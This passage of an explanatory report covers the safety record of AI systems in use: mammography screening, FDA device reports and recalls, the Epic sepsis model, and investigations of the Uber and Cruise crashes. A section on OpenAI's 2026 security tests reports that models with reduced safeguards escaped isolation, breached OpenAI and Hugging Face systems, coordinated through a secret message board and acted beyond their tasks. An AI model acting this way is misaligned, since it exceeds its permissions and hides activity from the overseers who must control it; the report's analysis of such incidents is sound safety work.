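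In the new process, a radiologist who reads a low-scoring examination alone may still become complacent and search less carefully. If this had caused many missed cancers, interval cancers would probably have increased. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish design, ScreenTrustCAD, which protects the readers' independence by having two radiologists read the images without seeing the software's result. An examination with a high score goes to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist selected it. This process performed better than conventional reading, but it still requires a second reading.

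MASAI's results also apply to version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later compared versions on Norwegian data. Version 2.1 gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. Under the MASAI rule, more of these cancers would have two readers with the new version. But the totals do not show whether version 2.1 gives a lower score to some cancers that version 1.7 scored 10. Any women with such cancers would lose their second reader, even though the newer software is better on average.

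## Records of medical devices and hospital systems in use

A trial such as MASAI follows a system for a limited time under close supervision. Once a device is in routine use, much of the public evidence about its safety comes from reports of problems. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Patients and doctors can also file reports.

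### Where the reported problems began

Researchers read 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about 25 devices that used machine learning, and assigned each report to the stage where the problem began. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main finding, which was that harm was particularly likely when the problem lay in how people used the device.

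In 218 of the 266 reports (82%), the problem was with the data entering the device. In 203 of these, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a broken part or a scanner arm that moved by itself. The other 15 involved data that reached the device with errors, such as an image with part cut off. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

Another 28 reports (11%) concerned the software inside the device, and 25 of those described a wrong or inaccurate result from an algorithm. A learned model may not have been at fault in all 25, because a device may contain several algorithms and only some of them learn from examples. The problem in 18 reports (7%) was how people used the device. In 11, someone operated it wrongly, for instance with unsuitable settings. In the other seven, someone used it for an unsuitable purpose or did not follow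 its instructions.

Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a ratio of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules probably exaggerate this difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but a user's harmless mistake is neither an injury nor a malfunction, so most such mistakes probably go unrecorded. If people made 100 mistakes, 10 of them harmful, and all 10 harmful mistakes but only 8 harmless ones led to reports, the database would show harm in 10 of 18 cases, although the true rate was 10%.

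A consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm for five people who were having heart attacks. The device looks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack, as its label states. The readings may have been correct, because the heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack. One user took the result to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error. In terms of STAMP, Leveson's accident model, the feedback was inadequate, because a user deciding whether to call an ambulance could not tell from the reading, even if it was correct, whether they were having a heart attack.

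In another case, two steps failed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, somebody apparently working at home on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target area in a radiotherapy plan. A later review missed the mistake, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The researchers gave every report a single cause, so they counted this one as a user's error and did not count the failed review. Their totals therefore cannot show how often two steps failed together.

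### Recalls

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

Recalls were much more common among devices that combined software with hardware (29 of 239, or 12.1%) than among standalone software (14 of 664, or 2.1%). After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimate a hazard ratio of 4.45, meaning that at any given time, companies recalled combined devices at about 4.45 times the rate for standalone software. The 95% credible interval is 1.92 to 10.66. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

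This might look like evidence that physical steps make an AI process more dangerous. But a machine with a motor, a battery or an implanted part can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that hardware faults alone led to recalls of 10.2% of machines, a figure chosen for illustration, and that software problems independently led to recalls at the same 2.1% rate as for standalone software. The combined rate would be

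1 − (1 − 0.102) × (1 − 0.021) ≈ 12.1%

The observed difference could therefore arise without any interaction between hardware and software. To find out what AI adds, researchers would need to compare each machine with a similar one without AI.

Ren and colleagues also recorded the types of problem reported for each device. Thirty-one devices had reports of usage problems, in which people did not use the device as its manufacturer expected, and 12 of those devices were recalled. The hazard ratio was 3.33, but its credible interval of 0.97 to 10.71 includes 1, the value for no difference. The researchers treated a ratio as raised if it had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, a fairly lenient standard.

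The paper concludes that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but its data cannot show this. For each device, the data record only whether each type of problem was reported, with no link to the reason for the recall. A scanner could have one report of a badly positioned patient and a recall for an overheating part. The report could also have come after the recall. Widely used devices probably attract more reports of every type, and their faults are more likely to be discovered.

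The result for reports with insufficient information supports this doubt. Their hazard ratio was 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87), almost as high as the ratio for usage problems, yet a vague report cannot make a product defective. Ren and colleagues suggest that vague reports may conceal serious faults. Vague reports may also be common for devices that attract many reports.

Some of the data on problems came from field safety notices, which manufacturers use to tell European customers about corrective actions. A recall is a corrective action, so a notice and a recall may come from the same decision.

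Devices with a clinical performance study were recalled less often (13 of 505, or 2.6%) than those without one (17 of 218, or 7.8%). This could mean testing with patients catches problems before sale, but the adjusted results are less clear. For devices with missing information about a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.84 to 3.52).

### What the reports leave out

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. An absence of reports is still poor evidence that a device is safe.

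Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues say that more than 98% of all the reports came from fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, most of the 823 devices had no reports. The counts do not show that the two products were more dangerous than others, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more.

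Many reports also lack basic facts, more often for AI devices than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

When records omit where a device failed, researchers cannot tell whether it fails mainly in small clinics, on intensive care wards or in patients' homes. A problem that depends on the surrounding process then looks like several unrelated faults.

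The recorded facts can also be wrong. Both reports classified as deaths came from users of the glucose monitor, but the people who reported the deaths did not attribute them to the device. In a report classified as an injury, a patient received a falsely reassuring heart analysis and later needed urgent care. The manufacturer found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on AI devices, of which only 108 were potentially related to AI and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

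Better forms would fix some of this, but the definition of a malfunction would still exclude many hazards. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction if the device did not perform as intended and a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Two reports in the database fit this definition because a monitoring system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. If the system had worked as intended but sent an alert to a nurse whose shift had just ended, the hospital would have had no malfunction to report.

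Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors are unlikely to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about it. In another of their examples, a program expresses a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, the quantity z in the formula for the preterm sepsis score. A doctor who reads a value of 0.5 as a 50% risk is wrong, because

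1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 62%

The calculation is correct, and the error arises only when the doctor interprets it.

Some faults in a model don't show up in a report about one patient. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high.

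Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every quarter about substantial changes to a model's training data or conditions of use. This would help when a company starts selling a device for a new population, but less when a hospital changes its own routine, because the manufacturer may not know about the change.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can find faults of this kind by comparing a model's scores with what happened to all its patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. Unlike the Dutch alarm for preterm infants, Epic's model was already used at hundreds of hospitals. Epic had developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question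 Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores for 38,455 hospital stays by adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. The share of flagged stays that involved sepsis was therefore

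(2,552 − 1,709) / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients the model correctly flagged. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and obtained an AUC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the studies' results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

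Epic disputed the Michigan findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis, but not when a warning would still have been useful.

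Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point to another possible reason for the gap. The original model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise in response to a doctor's decision. Such a model can look accurate on old records but give the doctor little new information.

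### More alerts from the same model

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how a change in patients can alter the work a model creates. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original Epic model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using the same threshold throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

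| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of their healthier patients, which can explain only part of the increase. If only patients without alerts had left, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 953 / 6,634 ≈ 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from higher scores among the patients who stayed or arrived.

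In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The pause protected staff from alert fatigue but also removed any useful warnings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts and need a plan for periods when there are too many.

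Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model later receives. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as a larger share of patients with fever and rapid breathing. Concept drift is a change in what the inputs indicate, as when the same symptoms more often come from a virus than from bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 could have caused both. The study of 24 hospitals found a heavier workload but did not measure the model's accuracy, so it does not show whether wrong alerts increased. Even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

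*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the accuracy of a research model that was trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied unchanged to patients from 2017 to 2019. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case of sepsis and raise seven more false alarms than it did with the earlier patients. The decline is modest, but it happened without a pandemic, and ward staff would find it hard to notice from week to week.

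Changes in hospital routine can also shift the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found shifts at one hospital after changes in the number of blood tests for heart failure (BNP) and clotting (D-dimer). It found no detectable shift at two hospitals that switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. An engineer who watched only for new equipment would have checked the new heart damage test and missed the change in how often doctors ordered the other two. The study also found that models transferred successfully from academic to community hospitals, but not in the other direction.

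### The second version

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic reported that by August 2025, 731 hospitals used it and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the new version across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

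| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version was better than the original at every site. But a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's score of 37, it would have received fewer alerts and missed more than 40% of the cases.

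The figures for whole hospital stays also overstate how useful the alerts are to a nurse. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. At the thresholds in the table, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap elsewhere. The AUC was 0.86 for whole stays but 0.62 for individual scores, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

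The model was already in use during the four-site study, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. As with the preterm alarm, alerts could therefore influence which patients counted as cases, here by prompting such orders. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

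The cases left out of the analysis show how the model depends on another department. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the result of a complete blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result. At Michigan, this was 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%

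of the total. Suppose Michigan's laboratory became faster and the excluded share fell to Emory's 9.8%. If the model still caught 60% of the remaining cases, it would catch

0.60 × (1 − 0.098) ≈ 54%

Nobody would have changed the model or its threshold. A shortage of laboratory staff could have the opposite effect, and a test of the model that excluded these patients would not detect it. These percentages might overstate the difference in harm, because some patients who have sepsis within an hour of arriving are so visibly ill that doctors would treat them without a score.

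## Accident investigations

Device reports seldom show how several steps combined to harm someone. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this, because they have logs, video and internal messages, and can question the people involved. Investigations usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point without a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates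 transport accidents without assigning blame.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres ahead. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
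| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without them it had no record of her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along the lane next to the car's. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last second and a half, although her successive positions led across the road towards it.

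Even with a correct classification, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because it never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for situations that required hard braking, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator heard the alert 0.2 seconds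 before impact, when hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

The delay was only part of the problem. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching full braking would have taken

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that, without the delay but with the same limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

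The Volvo had its own emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, it would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Even so, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the variations were not a random sample, so she did not necessarily have an 85% chance of escaping.

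Uber's test cars switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The conflict resembles the one between the two blogging add-ons that Kästner and colleagues describe. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on priority rules, and both systems then ran together.

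That left only the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and describes it as a typical effect of automation complacency.

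Uber had removed other protections, which made the operator's attention more important. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who did that job, had no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars.

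Without the second operator and the Volvo's automatic braking, the only protections left were Uber's software and one operator, and the software relied on the operator in an emergency. She had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The car's logs contain no report of a sensor or system failure.

Uber knew about the main hazards, including jaywalkers, whom its software did not account for. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met real ones. The NTSB calls these encounters routine in one passage and occasional in another. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

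Uber may have relied on its operators to avoid hitting jaywalkers. If so, its disciplinary records should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though it checked videos infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It fired nine of them and gave the other nine more training.

### San Francisco, 2023

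On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi with nobody inside ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at 21.7 mph, and the driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

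The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided the collision, but the car sent the braking command about half a second later. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

The Cruise car's software did not check for collisions between other road users, and it might have reacted sooner if it had. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the woman, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it braked because it detected an occupied space in front of the car.

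The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, because the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also found errors in the software's estimates of where the woman and the car were. Because of these mistakes, the car began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

A car pulls over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Moving to the kerb is often sensible after a scrape along the side, since a car standing in traffic is a hazard, but the same manoeuvre can kill a person who is under the car.

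The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph, and might have continued for up to 30 metres. It stopped early because the trapped woman made one wheel spin, and the software responded to the abnormal motion without recognising that anyone was there. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

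Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona could view the car's video. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Nobody can review a decision in a twentieth of a second, so this step was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. A safety driver in the car could also have prevented it.

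Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the accident is close to Leveson's description of one in which nothing failed. The software carried out a manoeuvre that Cruise's engineers had designed, but in a situation it could not recognise.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The second half of the case concerns how information travelled through the company. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

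Evidence of the dragging existed almost immediately. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car, but somebody told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Meanwhile, the communications staff, not yet knowing it was false, drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

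The full video from the car was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data. An engineering director had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and he told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees had received this information.

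The people who gave those briefings did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had left out the Nissan. The lawyers found no proof that anyone intended to deceive the regulators, but they did not interview the regulators, who accused Cruise of withholding information.

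California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledges on its website. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The omission did not cause the woman's injuries, but it matters for safety because a regulator controls a company partly by deciding whether its cars may stay on the road, and needs accurate feedback to decide. In STAMP's terms, both the regulator's lack of information about Cruise's cars and the cars' lack of information about the woman underneath are missing feedback.

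Whether the hazard was foreseeable depends on how narrowly it is described. Koopman quotes staff who considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an "insane hypothetical" event. The exact sequence is rare, but a car that has just hit something may well have a person under it, and Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to check. Both investigations excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, so neither could establish whether anyone at Cruise had raised this possibility before the accident.

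### OpenAI's security tests, 2026

In the third case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. In July 2026, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

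The models were running with reduced safeguards, for the good reason that a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about what it could do. But reduced safeguards are acceptable only while the isolation holds. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails around its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had a useful second barrier but did not use it in this test.

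The agents were also not isolated from one another. Fortune (2026) reports that they coordinated the attack through a secret message board. An assessor who assumed that each agent worked alone would have tested what one agent could do and missed what a group could do. Perrow calls unplanned connections of this kind interactive complexity.

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were involved, and during that time Hugging Face responded without help from the only company that could examine them. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that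 Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach emerged more than two months before it, according to an OpenAI technical report covered in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

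If staff missed a warning sign, better monitoring could help, and OpenAI plans to monitor the models' written reasoning and improve its alerts. If staff saw a warning sign and the tests continued anyway, the company needs a rule about who must stop a test and when. OpenAI also plans to centralise its incident response, which could help if the people in charge have the authority to stop research.

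OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. A model is aligned when its actions match the goals its developers intended. This case differs from the San Francisco accident because a barrier failed and the models did things their tasks did not require. It is still a process accident because the consequences depended on the reduced safeguards, the contact between agents and the slow detection.

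### The cases compared

| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | OpenAI's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical level | Each new classification erased the woman's earlier positions | The software lost track of the woman and inferred a side impact | Models acted against the goals of their tasks |
| Process level | A silent braking delay, no factory braking and an inattentive operator | The car moved off before remote staff could look | Reduced safeguards depended on isolation, which failed |
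| Organisational level | One operator per car, few video checks and no dedicated safety manager | No driver in the car; staff did not explain the dragging to regulators | Staff missed or did not act on warning signs |
| Foreseeability | High: Uber trained operators for jaywalkers and had caught some using phones | High for a person under the car, low for the exact sequence | High for the general behaviour, which had appeared in May |

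In each case, a company went without one protection because it relied on another. Uber relied on its operator when it disabled the Volvo's braking. Cruise let its cars move after a collision without human approval, which was safe only if the software had identified the collision correctly. OpenAI relied on isolation when it reduced the models' safeguards. The companies needed to test the protection they were relying on, under the conditions in which they would need it, because a test of the disabled or missing protection would not have revealed the danger.

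The Tempe case partly supports both Perrow and Leveson on added safeguards. The two braking systems conflicted, as Perrow would expect, but once engineers had planned how the systems would work together, the car had more protection than before.

Perrow's advice to loosen tight coupling fits the San Francisco accident better. A rule to stay still long enough for someone to look would have prevented the dragging, even without a better model of the world.

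### Hindsight

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Timelines make this bias worse because they leave out the many similar moments that did not lead to an accident.

The Cruise software's predictions of crossing paths for the Nissan and the woman, for example, look like an obvious warning to someone who knows that an accident followed five seconds later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi fleet records 10,000 such moments for every collision that follows. If the cars braked hard every time, the fleet would make 9,999 unnecessary emergency stops for each useful one, and another vehicle might run into the back of a stopping car. Uber had reason to take that risk seriously. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind,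 although the test car had not necessarily braked needlessly.

Hindsight is a weaker objection when the precaution has few drawbacks. A car that stays still for a minute after a collision causes little inconvenience, because collisions are rare. Keeping a person's earlier positions when their classification changes does not require more unnecessary braking. Uber made this change after the crash.

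Records made before an accident are also better evidence than opinions formed after it. Uber's training course and its list of phone violations existed before the Tempe crash, so nobody had to infer afterwards that the company could have known. The San Francisco evidence is weaker on this point because it consists mainly of later judgements about what a car or driver should have done. The signs at OpenAI dated from before the breach, but judging how clear they were would require knowing how many similar signs had led to nothing.

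### Causes without rates

Investigators can show that a factor contributed to an accident by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. The logs and simulations from the Tempe crash let them do this for several factors. The woman would probably have lived if the operator had been attentive, if the Volvo's braking had been active, or if the car had been running Uber's revised software, which in the company's own simulation began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

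Since any one of these changes might have been enough to prevent the accident, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the cause. Even a true statement about a single factor can mislead. Quinn Emanuel's report correctly points out that the San Francisco accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman, but Cruise could control when its own car moved and not what other drivers did. The NTSB names the Tempe operator's inattention as the probable cause, yet it addresses its recommendations to Uber, the federal regulator, Arizona and an association of state vehicle authorities, which can change the conditions for later tests.

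An investigation of a single accident cannot show how often such accidents happen. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. One event is too few for a useful estimate. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events, which gives

5,000,000 / 5.6 ≈ 900,000 miles per injury

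5,000,000 / 0.025 = 200,000,000 miles per injury

The same record is therefore compatible with anywhere from one injury every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. Even this range is valid only if the risk stayed constant, but Cruise presumably updated its software during those miles.

Accident investigations also lack comparison cases, as Perrow noticed. Investigators see the operator who was watching television when a woman crossed the road, but not the others who looked at their phones and arrived safely. To measure how much phone use increased the risk, they would need to know how common it was on trips without a crash. They can't estimate this from Uber's 18 violations, because the company rarely checked its videos and chose which ones to watch mainly in response to reports.

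Three severe cases in which organisational faults contributed do not show how often such faults lead to harm. The NTSB found a weak safety culture at Uber after a fatal crash, but it did not inspect every other company testing automated cars.

### Who investigates

How much an investigation reveals also depends on who pays for it and what it covers. The NTSB had no commercial interest in the result, obtained the car's data and examined every level from path prediction to state law. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and left the safety of the cars to others to assess. Exponent examined the technical causes, but Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants.

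Even a thorough investigation can fail to establish some facts. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that night. Quinn Emanuel learned of two relevant remote operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own incident and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, which excludes the warning signs from May. They have therefore checked much of the evidence on how the agents behaved during the attack, but the evidence on what OpenAI could have known beforehand comes mostly from OpenAI.

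Companies could provide better evidence on rates without waiting for another accident. Cruise, for example, could have used its logs to count how often its cars lost track of a pedestrian they had already detected, and how often they began to move within a second of a collision. Most of those events would have been harmless, so they would have supplied the comparison cases that an accident investigation lacks.

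## Interviews with the people who build and run these systems

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who interview developers can ask about ordinary work at dozens of organisations, including ones that have never had an accident. Several interview studies trace technical faults to decisions about pay, staffing or paperwork. The best-known studies are from 2020 to 2022, and more recent ones cover teams that buy labelled data or whole models from other companies.

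### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were applying AI in fields such as health, farming, lending and wildlife conservation. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The interviews took place remotely between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

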